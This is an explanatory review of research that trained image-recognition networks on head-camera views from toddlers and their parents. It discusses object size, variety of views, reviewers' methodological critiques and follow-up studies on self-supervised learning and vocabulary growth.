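# Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning: Neural Networks Trained on What Toddlers and Parents See

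## Why train a network on a toddler's view, and how does that view differ from a parent's?

In *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning* (2018), Bambach, Crandall and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on pictures from head cameras that toddlers and their parents wore while playing together with the same toys. The networks trained on the toddlers' pictures recognised the toys better than those trained on the parents' pictures.

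The paper's four authors came from two departments of Indiana University Bloomington. Sven Bambach and David Crandall worked on computer vision, which extracts information from images, while Linda B. Smith and Chen Yu studied how young children learn. The paper combines computer science and cognitive science, and Bambach, its first author, held a doctorate in both, according to Indiana University. The four used their network to measure differences between what toddlers and parents see, not to build a better toy recogniser or to model a child's brain. If they train the same network on two sets of pictures and give it the same test each time, the gap in its scores reflects a difference between the pictures.

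### Networks and the photographs they usually learn from

Bambach and colleagues used a convolutional neural network (CNN), which passes an image, represented as a grid of pixel values, through a stack of layers. An early layer slides small filters across the grid, and each filter gives a high value wherever the image matches its pattern, such as an edge at a particular slant. Deeper layers filter the output of earlier ones, so they detect more complicated patterns, and the last layers turn the result into one score per category. The network learns its filters during training. It receives an image labeled with the correct category, and backpropagation calculates how to adjust every filter slightly so that this category would have scored higher. The study used a well-known design called VGG16 and changed only the output layer, so that it gives 24 scores, one for each of 24 toys.

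The researchers also started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs. This common practice, called ImageNet pretraining, gives a network useful filters for edges, textures and shapes, which it then adapts as training continues on a smaller set of images. Both the "toddler" and "parent" networks had therefore learned from a very large number of ordinary photographs before they were trained on any frames of toy play. In *Active Object Manipulation Facilitates Visual Object Learning*, a follow-up on the same recordings, Tsutsui, Zhi and colleagues (2019) concede that toddlers' brains probably do not do anything like this. They argue that some prior training still makes sense because a 19-month-old has already seen the equivalent of millions of images, even if ImageNet is a poor match for what the child saw.

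A photographer chooses the angle and distance, and takes the picture when the object looks right. Smith and Slone (2017), in *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, point out that the standard training images are photographs "taken and framed by adults", so they show what looks good to a fully developed visual system. The scenes that system learned from as it developed may have looked quite different, which is a reason to train networks on what toddlers see.

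### The argument from short arms

Smith and Slone note that two-year-olds easily generalise an object's name from one example. A child who sees a green tractor working in a field, and hears its name, will from then on recognise red tractors and antique tractors, and will not apply the word to a backhoe. Superior learning machinery need not be the whole explanation. Smith and Slone argue that all learning depends on both the machinery and the data, and that the data children get are very different from the image sets used to train machine vision. Since toddlers plainly succeed, their learning machinery must be able to exploit the regularities in their everyday experience, so describing those data would also help explain the machinery.

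Those regularities change with age. Babies under three months see faces for more than 15 minutes of every waking hour. By their first birthday this falls to about six minutes, and other people's hands, mostly handling objects, have taken the place of faces. At eight to ten months, babies still lack the balance and hand skills for long bouts of play, so they often see the world from a distance, as a cluttered scene. After their first birthday they pick things up, and because they have short arms and lean in to look, a single object comes to fill their view. Smith and Slone argue that this removes much of the recognition problem before any learning mechanism is involved, because it leaves little doubt about which object to learn from or which object a name refers to.

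Handling an object also turns it, so the child gets many different pictures of one thing, linked by their closeness in time and by the child's continued hold on the object. Smith and Slone cite a then-unpublished head-mounted eye-tracking study by Slone, in which the variability of a toy's orientation in the image at 15 months predicted how many object names the same child knew at 21 months. This is a correlation, and a child who is ahead in handling toys might be ahead in talking for other reasons. Their claim that such views also help a machine relies on an earlier network study by Bambach, Crandall, Smith and Yu, so the essay and the experiments are not independent evidence. Smith and Slone call the child's data on a few things massive, so this is not an argument about learning from little data.

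### The play sessions

For the 2018 paper, the group brought 26 child-parent pairs, one at a time, into a room with 24 toys scattered on the floor and told them only to play. The children were between 15.2 and 24.2 months old, with an average age of 19.4 months. Child and parent each wore a head camera and an eye tracker, which is a second small camera pointed at the eye, and a fifth camera filmed the pair from a third-person view. The head cameras covered about 70 degrees horizontally. The wearer's field of view is everything the head camera captures at one moment, and the egocentric view is the scene as recorded from the wearer's position.

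Pairs played for between 3.4 and 11.6 minutes, or about 200 minutes in all. Human coders used the gaze data to label each frame with the toy, if any, that the person was looking at, called the attended object. Bambach and colleagues kept only the frames with an attended object, 258,250 from toddlers and 217,290 from parents. At 30 frames a second, each set of cameras produced roughly 350,000 frames, so the toddlers were looking at a toy a little over 70% of the time and the parents about 60%. The parents presumably spent more of the remaining time watching their children.

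Toddlers also made fewer but longer looks than parents. They made 4,553 looks averaging 1.86 seconds, while parents made 5,052 averaging 1.40 seconds. In *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2024) later investigated the source of such a difference, using gaze data from 38 pairs playing with 24 toys. In the 28 pairs they could analyse, toddlers holding an object looked at it longer than adults holding one did, but there was no reliable difference for objects the person was not holding.

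The parent also helps shape the training images that come from the toddler's view. Tsutsui and colleagues labelled 249,287 of the toddler frames by who was holding the attended toy. The child held it in 99,190 frames (40%), the parent in 70,869 (28%), and nobody in the other 79,228 (32%).

### Bigger toys

Most of the toys that parents attended to filled less than 10% of their field of view, while a large share of those that toddlers attended to filled more than 20%. The researchers measured these sizes with an object-detection program, which they trained by drawing boxes around the toys in about 1,200 frames. The program found the attended toy at least once in 97% of the toddlers' looks but in only 83% of the parents', and the researchers suspect that it missed parents' toys because they appeared small. If so, the measurements leave out some of the smallest parental views, and the real gap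 is slightly wider than reported.

In a random sample of 10,000 toddler frames, the median attended toy took up about 10% of the view, so "one object fills the view" overstates the typical frame. The toddlers differ from the parents in how often the attended toy takes up much more of the view than that.

Bambach and colleagues suggest several causes: children are closer to the ground, their arms are shorter, and they may bring things up to their faces. An older experiment helps to separate these causes. In *Not your mother's view* (2011), Smith, Yu and Pereira sat ten toddlers at a small table, each with a parent and three toys at a time. The toys took up 15% of the toddler's image and 5% of the parent's. One toy was at least twice as large as all the others together in 30% of toddler frames, against 8% of parent frames. Half of the parents sat on the floor, which put their eyes about 44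 cm from the middle of the table, compared with 43 cm for the toddlers. These parents' results did not differ reliably from those of the parents on chairs. With five parents in each position, the test could have missed a modest effect, but a threefold gap that remains at equal eye height must owe a good deal to what toddlers do with their hands and bodies.

Two earlier papers also reported toy sizes, but their numbers look much smaller because they counted every toy in view, including those nobody was looking at. Bambach, Crandall and colleagues recorded ten pairs for *Active Viewing in Toddlers Facilitates Visual Object Learning* (2016), using head cameras but no eye trackers, and drew boxes around all visible toys in one frame every five seconds. They reused those frames in *An Egocentric Perspective on Active Vision and Visual Object Learning in Toddlers* (2017). The earlier cameras also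 had a different lens, which is another reason not to compare these percentages with those in the 2018 paper.

| Study | Toys counted | Measure | Toddler's view | Parent's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bambach and colleagues, 2016 | all visible | toys that fill 2% of the view or less | 28.3% | 42.3% |
| Bambach and colleagues, 2017 | all visible | average size of a toy | 5.2% of view | 2.8% of view |
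| Bambach and colleagues, 2017 | all visible | average number of toys in view | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Bambach and colleagues, 2018 | attended only | size of a toy | many above 20% of view | most below 10% of view |

The direction of the difference is the same each time. With toys strewn across the floor, the average toddler frame still contained ten of them, so the difference in clutter is smaller than descriptions of a single dominant object might suggest. Toys were also no better centred in the toddlers' frames than in the parents'.

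In their 2018 comparison, Bambach and colleagues also measured ImageNet, where objects appear large, much as they do to toddlers. Photographers and toddlers both fill their view with an object, while a parent glancing across a floor full of toys sees small ones. So if adult photographs are a poor guide to what children learn from, object size is not the reason. A better candidate is that a photo collection contains many different cars, with about one picture of each, while a child looks at the same toy car again and again.

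### More varied views, with a caution

To measure how varied those repeated views are, Bambach and colleagues used GIST features. GIST turns an image into a list of numbers that describes its coarse layout, roughly how strong the edges at each orientation are in each region of the picture. It ignores what the object is. The GIST distance between two pictures x and y is the ordinary straight-line distance between their lists:

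d(x, y) = √ Σᵢ (gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(y))²

The group computed the distance between pairs of pictures of the same toy and plotted how often each value occurred. Two pictures of a toy car from nearly the same angle have a small distance, while a side view and a view from below have a large one. The parents' distances were mostly small. The toddlers' pictures also included many near-duplicates, but their distribution had a longer tail of dissimilar pairs.

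Tsutsui, Crandall and Yu (2021), in *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views*, describe the rare views of two of the toys. For a blue car, children and parents shared a core of typical views, but the children also had outliers, including a cluster of pictures of the car's underside that the parents' data lacked. For a SpongeBob doll, the children's views were again more varied, but by much less. The doll looks similar from most directions and the car does not, so the extra variety seems to come largely from the viewing angle.

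The 2016 study gives some reason to be cautious about this. Bambach and colleagues measured variety separately for each of 24 toys, comparing only pictures from the same person. One measure shrank every picture to ten by ten colour pixels and averaged the squared differences between pairs. By that measure, the toddlers' views were more varied for 20 toys, and a greyscale version gave 21. By GIST, they were more varied for 15. A fair coin tossed 24 times comes up heads 15 or more times in about 15% of tries, so the GIST count on its own is weak evidence. The chance of 20 or more heads is less than one in a thousand.

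The pixel measure responds to anything that changes the colours in the patch, including a shadow or a hand across the toy. GIST is closer to measuring what matters for the theory, which is whether the toy is seen from different sides. So the 2016 data from ten pairs show fairly clearly that toddlers' pictures of a toy vary more, but much less clearly that toddlers look at it from more angles. The evidence for more angles comes mainly from the 2018 recordings, which included more pairs and were analysed only for attended toys. Even there, apparent size could affect the measure, because a parent's small, distant toy has less visible detail in which two pictures could differ.

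Toddlers see objects from many sides but favour certain views, as Smith and Slone had already noted. In most of these views, the object's long axis lies across the line of sight, which is the easy way to hold it. Pereira, Endejan and Smith (2026), in *Visual Sensitivities in Toddlers' Hands Provide a Foundation for Shape Perception*, checked this with 90 children aged 12 to 38 months, who explored four simple objects one at a time. The researchers matched the pose of the object in 3,664 head-camera images and compared the result with 8,000 random rotations. The toddlers' views were biased in ways that make the object's shape easier to pick out.

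All of these sessions used toys that researchers had supplied. In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025) instead used recordings of daily life, covering 87 mealtimes of 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months and eight kinds of everyday object, such as cups, spoons and chairs. On average, a single item, such as the child's own cup, accounted for 48% of an infant's encounters with its kind. Images of that item were often nearly alike and sometimes very different, a mixture Ramirez and colleagues call "lumpy". The toddlers' toy play showed the same mixture, although the mealtime study compared the colours of whole images rather than GIST features of single objects, and its infants were too young for much of the handling that Smith and Slone describe.

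## How much better did networks learn from the toddlers' views, and is the comparison fair?

In 2018, Bambach and colleagues tested whether a network learns more when toys appear larger and views are more varied. This seems plausible, but measuring size and variety does not show it. They first turned the head-camera frames into images that a network could learn from.

### From camera frame to training image

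A head camera records its whole picture sharply, while a person sees fine detail only close to the point they are looking at. The researchers imitated this with existing software that leaves a frame unchanged at the gaze point and blurs it increasingly towards the edges, in line with measurements of human vision. They then cropped the frame to a square centred on the gaze point. The narrowest crops were 30 degrees wide, roughly the region that people see in detail. Wider ones went up in steps of 10 degrees to the camera's full 70, because a toddler might learn from more or less of the scene.

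The researchers cropped the toddlers' and parents' views at five widths each, which made ten sets of training images. They rescaled every crop to 224 by 224 pixels, so a toy in a 30-degree crop appears more than twice as wide as the same toy in a 70-degree crop. They didn't add mirrored or shifted copies of the images, a common way to enlarge a training set, because they wanted the network to learn only from views that the toddlers and parents had actually had.

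### Training and testing

The most popular toy drew about four times as many looks as the least popular, and a network trained on such a mixture can do well by guessing the popular toys too often. Bambach and colleagues corrected for this in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

L(θ) = −Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Nⱼ) · [yᵢ = j] · ln fⱼ(xᵢ, θ)

Here xᵢ is a training image and yᵢ is the toy it shows. The bracket equals 1 when the image shows toy j and 0 otherwise. fⱼ is the score between 0 and 1 that a network with filters θ gives to toy j, and Nⱼ is the number of training images of that toy.

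Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20,000 images of the helmet and 5,000 of the shovel, and that the network always gives the right toy a score of 0.5. Each image then adds −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, to the error. Without the weights, the helmet images would add about 13,900 in total and the shovel images about 3,500, so training would mostly improve recognition of the helmet. Dividing each toy's total by its number of images brings both totals to 0.69, so one shovel image counts as much as four helmet images.

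The test pictures came from the group's 2016 study. Bambach and colleagues placed each toy on a black cloth and photographed it from eight sides, with the camera looking down at 45 degrees. They rotated each photograph to eight angles and made a zoomed-out copy of every result, which gave 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 pictures of each toy and 3,072 in all. This clean test set was therefore made from only 192 photographs. None of them shows a toy from below, so the toddlers' views of a car's underside could help only indirectly. Random guessing would get 1 in 24 right, or about 4.2%.

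In 2018 the researchers tested each network on the clean set after every epoch, or pass through the training images. They stopped training once accuracy had not risen for at least two epochs, and recorded the best score. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same images produce slightly different networks. The researchers therefore trained ten networks for each condition and reported the average score with a 95% confidence interval.

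### The toddlers' networks won

Networks trained on toddler images beat those trained on parent images at all five crop widths, with or without the blur. Bambach and colleagues report the accuracies only in a graph. The blur raised accuracy only where toys were small and the view was cluttered, as in the parents' 60- and 70-degree crops. There it suppressed the neighbouring toys, but elsewhere it mainly removed some detail from the attended toy.

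The 2016 study by Bambach and colleagues, which does give figures, used an older network design, AlexNet, also pretrained on ImageNet. They had no gaze data, so they trained on every visible toy. They also made the test harder. In one version they covered one, two or three quarters of each test picture with grey boxes, in all 14 possible combinations. In another they removed the colour from the training and test images.

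| Test in the 2016 study | Trained on toddler images | Trained on parent images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test set | 79.6% | 73.3% |
| Clean test set, parts hidden | 56.1% | 51.3% |
| Clean test set, greyscale | 52.3% | 43.5% |
| Clean test set, greyscale, parts hidden | 30.3% | 26.4% |
| Unused images from the same group's cameras | 89.9% | 93.1% |
| The same, greyscale | 76.9% | 83.1% |

On the clean test set, the toddlers' networks scored 6.3 percentage points higher than the parents' networks, making about a quarter fewer mistakes. The lead grew to 8.8 points without colour, so the toddlers' networks were not simply better at learning the toys' colours. They did as well or better on 16 of the 24 toys, but the parents' networks were ahead on the other eight.

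In the last two rows the order reverses, and the networks trained on parents' views do better. For these tests the researchers set aside a sixth of each group's images, trained on the rest, and repeated this until every image had been used for testing once. The split was random, so a test image could have been taken a few seconds after a training image, by the same camera in the same room. Parents' images of a toy also resemble one another more than toddlers' do, which makes this test easier for the parents' networks. These networks therefore learned to recognise the toys well in parents' images, but the toddlers' networks generalised better to other kinds of pictures.

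### Stopping at the best test score

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the 2018 paper by Bambach and colleagues, published three reviews of it. One reviewer called using test images to decide when to stop training "a no-no in computer vision". Researchers usually choose the stopping point using separate images and save the test for the end. If a network scores 70%, 74% and 71% on the test after successive epochs, reporting the 74% takes advantage of luck.

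The researchers stopped training each network at its best test score because they wanted the point where it generalised best, and they did this for both groups. This rule inflates the accuracies, but it favours the toddlers' networks only if their scores vary more from epoch to epoch, which the paper doesn't rule out. The 2016 results are a better defence of the comparison. Bambach and colleagues stopped that training when it had settled, after about 12 epochs, and the toddlers' networks still did better. The stopping rule is therefore a reason to distrust the exact accuracies in the 2018 graph, but only a weak reason to doubt which group did better.

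### Were the toddlers' pictures simply closer to the test?

Two of the reviewers raised a more serious problem, which is that the test pictures and the toddlers' views both show toys close up. A network learns to recognise an object at different sizes partly by seeing it at different sizes, so the toddlers' images may have prepared it for this test without being better for learning in general. Bambach and colleagues replied that the toys fill about 75% of a test picture and 12.9% of the toddlers' field of view.

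The reviewer who reports these two figures found it very interesting that the networks did so well despite the gap, and raised the paper's score. Toys in the parents' views were mostly smaller, so they were even further from the test images' 0.75. Cropping makes toys fill more of the image, but it doesn't remove the difference between toddlers' and parents' views. A 30-degree square covers about a quarter of the camera frame, so a toy that fills 0.129 of the frame would fill roughly half of the crop if all of it fell inside, while a toy that fills 0.05 would fill about a fifth. Another reviewer noted that accuracy was highest with the 30-degree crops and lowest with the 70-degree ones, as one would expect if similarity to the test images helps.

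The obvious control is to crop both groups' images so that the toys take up the same share of the picture. One reviewer asked for this, and another, despite raising the score, complained after the authors' reply that it was still missing. The 2016 study comes close to providing it. In *Exploring Inter-Observer Differences in First-Person Object Views using Deep Learning Models*, Bambach, Zhang and colleagues explain that the training images from those recordings were cut-outs of the toys, all rescaled to one size. Near and distant toys therefore filled the network's input equally, and training on the toddlers' views still led by 6.3 points.

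Rescaling cannot restore detail. The average toy fills 5.2% of the toddlers' view. At the resolution of the 2016 cameras, that is about as many pixels as a square 219 pixels wide, close to the network's 224-pixel input. The parents' average of 2.8% gives a square about 161 pixels wide, and enlarging it to 224 adds no information. So the 2016 result makes it unlikely that matching the test's object size explains the toddlers' whole lead, but it doesn't show how much of the lead comes from sharper pictures and how much from more varied ones. The 2018 paper examines this in further experiments that split the toddlers' images by object size and by variety.

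### More frames, or different children?

In the 2018 study, the toddlers supplied 19% more training frames than the parents. This could matter, but the extra frames come from longer looks, and neighbouring frames of one look are nearly identical. The parents had more separate looks. In the 2016 study, Bambach and colleagues had fewer toddler images than parent images (9,646 against 11,313), drew equally from each toy, and still found that the toddlers' networks did better. The number of images is therefore a poor explanation for the result.

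The confidence intervals are easier to misread. Ten networks trained on the same images differ only through chance events in training. Their spread indicates how an eleventh network might perform, but not how the results might change if the researchers recorded 26 other families. If three or four children happened to produce excellent pictures, all ten networks would benefit, and the interval would be just as narrow.

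Bambach and colleagues used the 2016 recordings to train a separate set of ten networks on each of 17 people's images, about 1,070 images per person. Repeated runs for one person agreed to within about 3 percentage points on average, but accuracy varied widely from person to person. One person's networks recognised their worst toy 7% of the time and their best toy 96% of the time. The researchers pooled toddlers and adults to have enough people, so these results do not show whether networks trained on an individual toddler's images tend to do better than those trained on a parent's. The "significant" difference reported in 2018 is therefore between two particular sets of images.

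The same experiment shows that network design matters. VGG16 reached 61% on average with the best training method, but InceptionV3, a newer design, memorised the small training sets within two or three epochs and then scored barely above chance on the clean pictures. ResNet50 scored between the two. A conclusion about children's views should not depend on one design, so it is reassuring that the comparison between toddlers and parents had the same result with at least AlexNet and VGG16.

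### Learning without labels or pretraining

Every network so far had help that no toddler gets. Each was trained on many thousands of images labelled with the toy's name, and started with filters pretrained on ImageNet. This pretraining may favour the toddlers' images over the parents', because ImageNet's objects are about as large as the toys in the toddlers' images.

In a study published in *Developmental Science* in June 2026, Yu and colleagues removed both kinds of help. They used 38 pairs from the same collection of recordings, with children aged 12.3 to 24.3 months. The families were therefore not an entirely new group, and Chen Yu worked on both studies. The team trained a ResNet18 with no pretraining on gaze-centred crops 14 degrees wide, including crops from moments when the eyes were moving between toys. The toddler and adult training sets each had 559,522 images.

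They used self-supervised learning, in which a network trains without labels. The idea is that things in the world change more slowly than their images do. A toy that turns in a child's hand produces a stream of different pictures, but it remains the same toy, so a network that gives similar internal descriptions to views close in time may come to recognise it from any side. In the main version, called SimCLR-TT, the network turns a frame at time t into a list of numbers zₜ, and does the same for a frame a short time ΔT later. Yu and colleagues give the loss as

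L = −log [ exp(sim(zₜ, zₜ₊ΔT)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zₜ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where "sim" measures how similar two descriptions are, and the sum in the denominator runs over the other images in the current batch, including the later frame. The constant τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes degrees of similarity. The loss falls when the two neighbouring frames get similar descriptions and when the rest of the batch gets different ones. The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its descriptions, using labelled images. Names enter only at this last step, to find out what the network has already learned to tell apart.

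With 30 pairs for training and eight for testing, networks trained on the toddlers' images reached an accuracy of 0.863, compared with 0.851 for the adults' images. The spread over three training runs was 0.011 for toddlers and 0.028 for adults, so the gap of 0.012 is well within the noise. The toddlers' images also gave slightly higher accuracy at the three other crop sizes Yu and colleagues tried, by 0.005 to 0.014, but those tests reuse the same recordings and add little independent evidence. The toddlers' advantage in the earlier experiments nearly disappears when the data are pooled.

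The toddlers' advantage reappears when each network learns from one person. In the 28 pairs with usable gaze data, the toddlers' networks were more accurate on average than the adults' (p = 0.0053). If both groups' recordings were equally useful, a difference at least this large would occur about once in 190 tries. This analysis compares individual people, which was not possible with the ten repeated networks from 2018.

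Accuracy correlated strongly with how long a person looked at a toy at a stretch, but only weakly with their total time looking at toys. This fits the toddlers' longer looks at toys they were holding (p = 0.003). A further experiment, which increased the interval ΔT between the paired frames, makes the connection more plausible. The toddlers' networks improved as ΔT rose to 1.5 seconds, while the adults' only got worse. Because parents' looks are shorter, a parent has often moved on to another toy after 1.5 seconds, and the network then learns to treat two different toys as one. The evidence is still correlational, since toddlers who look for longer may also hold the toy closer or turn it more.

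This advantage also differs from the one in 2018. VGG16 learned from single labelled images and made no use of their order, so long looks could not have helped it in this way. Toddlers' recordings were more useful in both studies, but partly for different reasons.

The newer study, a 2024 preprint, uses a weaker test. Yu and colleagues describe its labelled images as crops from the toddlers' own frames. If the adults' networks were tested on the same images, the test favoured the toddlers' networks in a way that the earlier photographs on black cloth did not. The preprint also reports that the gap between the toddlers' and adults' networks widened when the classifier had fewer labelled images and tended to close with more balanced ones.

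The parents also don't represent adults in general. In all of these experiments, the toddler was absorbed in a toy while the parent was partly watching the toddler. Yu and colleagues point out that the parents were looking after a child as they played, and that an adult alone with the toys might look at them quite differently.

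## Is it the size of the objects, the variety of views, or both?

Toddlers' and parents' images differ in several ways, so comparing the two groups can't show which difference matters. Bambach and colleagues therefore compared only subsets of the toddlers' images. In one experiment they divided the images by how large the toy appeared, and in another by how varied the views were.

### Large toys against small ones

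To test the effect of object size, Bambach and colleagues randomly drew 10,000 toddler frames in which their detection program had found the attended toy. They split the frames at the median toy size into two training sets of 5,000. The toys filled 6.8% of the view on average in one set and 19.6% in the other. VGG16 networks trained on the larger toys were significantly more accurate on the clean test set. This was a more direct comparison than in their 2017 study, where they set a minimum size for the toys in the training images.

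The researchers rescaled every training image to 224 by 224 pixels, so they concluded that the result was "not due to a direct size effect". They thought a large toy probably gives a sharper picture after rescaling, and that the network learns better from sharper pictures.

In this experiment, "Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning" used the detected boxes only to sort the frames. The training images were squares of a fixed width around the gaze point. Rescaling changes everything in such a square by the same factor, so a toy that filled most of the square still filled most of the input. Rescaling would have removed the differences in toy size if the researchers had cut out each toy and stretched it to fill the network's input, as they did in 2016.

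The size of the effect is easy to estimate. The camera frame was 640 pixels wide and covered about 70 degrees, so a 30-degree square was about 274 pixels wide. If the whole toy falls inside the crop, the average toy gets roughly this much of the network's input:

| Training image | Average toy, small half | Average toy, large half |
|---|---|---|
| 30-degree crop | 14,000 pixels (a square of 118 by 118) | 40,000 pixels (200 by 200) |
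| Whole camera frame | 3,400 pixels (58 by 58) | 9,800 pixels (99 by 99) |

The large toys cover nearly three times the area in both cases. The experiment can't distinguish an effect of detail from an effect of size. Shrinking a 274-pixel square to 224 pixels removes a third of the pixels from every toy, so the large toys keep more detail only because they cover more of the image.

The amount of background changes too. In a 30-degree crop, the floor, hands and other toys take up about 72% of the picture around the average small toy and about 20% around the average large toy. The large toys are also closer in size to those in the test pictures.

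A simulation helps to separate the effect of size from that of clutter. In *Embodied vision for learning object representations*, Aubret, Teulière and Triesch (2022) had a simulated agent look at toys in a virtual house, and trained a network on the resulting images with the self-supervised method SimCLR-TT. Reducing the distance to each toy to 0.7 of its original value, which roughly doubles the toy's area in the image, made the network's descriptions more useful for recognising the toys. This also happened against a blank background, so less clutter can't be the whole reason. Aubret and colleagues suggest that this kind of network is better at picking up large features.

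However, the simulation moved the toys closer in the test images too, which may have made the test easier. A closer toy also takes up more pixels, so the simulation doesn't separate size from detail. Still, it makes it harder to accept that size had no direct effect in the 2018 study.

### Similar views, diverse views and a random sample

Bambach and colleagues suspected that both the near-duplicates and the rare views in the toddlers' images are useful. The near-duplicates could help a learner form a prototype, or central example of how a toy looks, while the rare views could help it recognise the toy from other sides.

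To test this, Bambach and colleagues again sampled 10,000 toddler frames. They cut out each toy and computed its GIST features. For any set S of these images, the total GIST distance is

D(S) = Σ d(x, y), summed over all pairs of images x and y in S

The researchers wanted the 2,500 images with the largest total as their diverse set, and the 2,500 with the smallest total as their similar set. Nobody could check every possibility, because the number of ways to choose 2,500 images from 10,000 has more than 2,400 digits. They used an approximation that adds one image at a time:

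1. For the diverse set, start with the two images that are farthest apart.
2. Average the features of the images chosen so far, which gives the centre of the set.
3. Add the image farthest from that centre, and repeat from step 2 until the set is full.

They built the similar set by starting with the two closest images and repeatedly adding the image nearest to the centre. They also drew a random set of the same size, which preserves the toddlers' mixture of views.

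Networks trained on the diverse set did better than those trained on the similar set, and networks trained on the random set did best. Bambach and colleagues suggest that the toddlers' mixture "may be optimal for object recognition".

The random sample did better than the two extremes, but this is weak evidence that its mix of views is the best one. The similar set is built outwards from the two most similar images in the sample, which are probably neighbouring frames from a single look, so it may cluster around an unusual view. The diverse set leaves out the common views and may collect oddities, such as a toy mostly hidden by a hand. It can also contain near-duplicates, since several pictures of a car's underside may all lie far from the centre. A random sample of almost any collection, including the parents' images, might do better than sets chosen in this way. Bambach and colleagues didn't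 use the parents' images in this experiment.

### What the reviewers wanted

One reviewer of Bambach and colleagues' paper had much the same worry about the similar set. Its pictures didn't all seem to show canonical views, the standard views by which people recognise an object, and the reviewer found it unsurprising that a narrow range of other views led to poor learning. The reviewer thought it would be more interesting to know whether a narrow range of canonical views is also bad, and suggested choosing a few such views by hand and building the similar set around them.

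These experiments also don't make up for the missing control for toy size, because size and variety may go together within the toddlers' images too. A child who brings a toy close often turns it, so the large half may also have contained more varied views. Toys that appear small show less detail, so the diverse set may have contained more images in which the toy appears large.

Another reviewer asked whether someone with a limited number of images should collect only views in which the objects appear very large, with a little variety, or very varied views that include some small ones. The reviewer wanted experiments that combined the two factors, and still didn't know how to combine them after reading the researchers' reply.

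### A recipe for variety

In 2021 Tsutsui and colleagues partly answered this question, after first correcting a weakness in the earlier design. The 2018 team had picked each set of images from all the toys at once, which could leave some toys with very few pictures. Tsutsui and colleagues picked similar and diverse images separately for each toy and used the same number of images for each toy.

The researchers then trained VGG16 networks on 30-degree crops, with 25, 50, 100 or 200 images per toy, and varied the proportion of similar and diverse images. With 25 images per toy, or 600 in total, networks trained only on diverse images recognised about 52% of the clean test pictures, and those trained only on similar images about 32%. The gap closed at 200 images per toy, which they attribute to the similar set having become quite varied. At every number of images, networks trained on a mixture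 did better than those trained on either kind alone.

At 100 and 200 images per toy, a mixture of 75% similar and 25% diverse images worked as well as the toddlers' original distribution. At 25 and 50 images, the original distribution was better than any mixture. Tsutsui and colleagues conclude that something besides the combination of similar and diverse images makes the toddlers' data useful. It may be the views that are neither typical nor rare. With 25 images per toy, a random sample includes some of these views, while the 75/25 mixture has about 19 images from the similar extreme and six from the diverse extreme. Toy size may also have differed between the sets, since the mixtures were defined only by variety.

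The reviewer who asked for a recipe also wanted a test on a public image collection. Tsutsui and colleagues used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, to train networks on 12 categories such as buses and horses, with up to 4,000 photographs each. They tested the networks on pictures of three-dimensional computer models from a library called ShapeNet. Diverse photographs again worked better than similar ones, and a mixture worked best. This time the best mixture also beat a random sample, so the usual practice of random sampling isn't always best. Some of that lead could be luck, because the best of several mixtures was compared with only one random baseline. The task also differed from the toy experiments, which tested networks on the same 24 objects they had trained on. Here the networks had to recognise new objects, which requires coping with differences within a category, such as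 those between buses.

Ramirez and colleagues later tested whether the lumpy mixture they had found in infants' mealtimes helps networks recognise new objects. They built small training sets from ShapeNet models and photographs of animals' faces. In the lumpy sets, a few individuals, such as one particular dog, supplied most of the pictures, while in the uniform sets all individuals contributed equally. The networks, which had no pretraining, had to recognise the category of individuals they had never seen. Accuracy was about 3.8 percentage points higher with the lumpy sets, and the advantage appeared with all three network designs and both image sources. The gain is small, but an even spread of individuals is usually considered better for generalisation. The researchers have not yet separated the effect of seeing a few individuals very often from the effect of seeing them in varied ways.

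The kind of variety may matter as well as the amount. Pereira and colleagues found that an object's longest axis was within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the line of sight in 37% of toddlers' views, compared with 17% of random rotations. They predict that such a restricted set of views will be better for learning three-dimensional shape than a complete sample of possible views. No one has tested this directly, but it would fit the reviewer's suggestion that a narrow set of well-chosen views might do well.

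### Who holds the toy?

If size mattered most, the best training images should be those in which children hold the toys themselves, because these toys appear largest. Tsutsui and colleagues tested this in 2019, using frames they had sorted by who was holding the toy the toddler was attending to. All the frames came from the toddlers' cameras, including those in which the parent held the toy.

Tsutsui and colleagues gave a simple classifier between one and 50 training images per toy. A VGG16 network pretrained on ImageNet, with no further training on the toys, turned each image into a list of features. The classifier then labeled each test image with the name of the toy in the training image that had the closest features. The researchers repeated this with 100 random draws of training images to average out the luck of getting good or bad examples.

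Images of held toys gave better accuracy than images of toys nobody was holding, however many images the researchers used. Toys nobody held also looked smaller, which Tsutsui and colleagues consider one reason for the difference. Variety of views could be another, since a toy lying on the floor doesn't turn.

The researchers were surprised to find no significant difference between toys held by the child and toys held by the parent. Child-held toys were larger on average and included more very large views, so they should have had an advantage if only size mattered. Tsutsui and colleagues suggest that parent-held images have some undiscovered quality that makes up for the toys' smaller size. For example, parents may hold a toy up so that the child can see it clearly, while a child's own hands may cover more of it. It may also be that once a toy is large enough, making it larger adds little.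 The method could also hide a modest benefit, because the classifier uses only the closest training picture and the network never learns from the others.

This result also complicates the idea that toddlers learn well because they handle things themselves, since a parent's demonstration was as useful to these classifiers as the child's own play. But these classifiers compare single pictures, so they can't use the order of the views or the feeling of turning a toy by hand. The order can matter for other learning methods, as Yu and colleagues found when they linked learning to the length of toddlers' looks.

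### Varied views and children's vocabulary

These results all concern what machines can learn from children's views. Slone, Smith and Yu (2019), in *Self-generated variability in object images predicts vocabulary growth*, examined whether children who see more varied views also learn better. They used eye trackers to record 22 infants aged 15 months as each played with a parent and six unfamiliar objects for about six minutes.

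For each frame, a computer program found the object the infant was looking at and measured the angle of its longest axis in the image. The researchers sorted these angles into 12 bins of 15 degrees and calculated the entropy, a measure of how evenly the frames were spread:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of frames in bin i. An object always seen at the same angle has an entropy of 0, and one seen equally often at all angles has an entropy of about 3.58. While the infants handled the objects, entropy ranged from 2.57 to 3.53. Entropy measures a different kind of variety than GIST does. Spinning a toy like a propeller facing the child raises the entropy, although the child still sees the same side.

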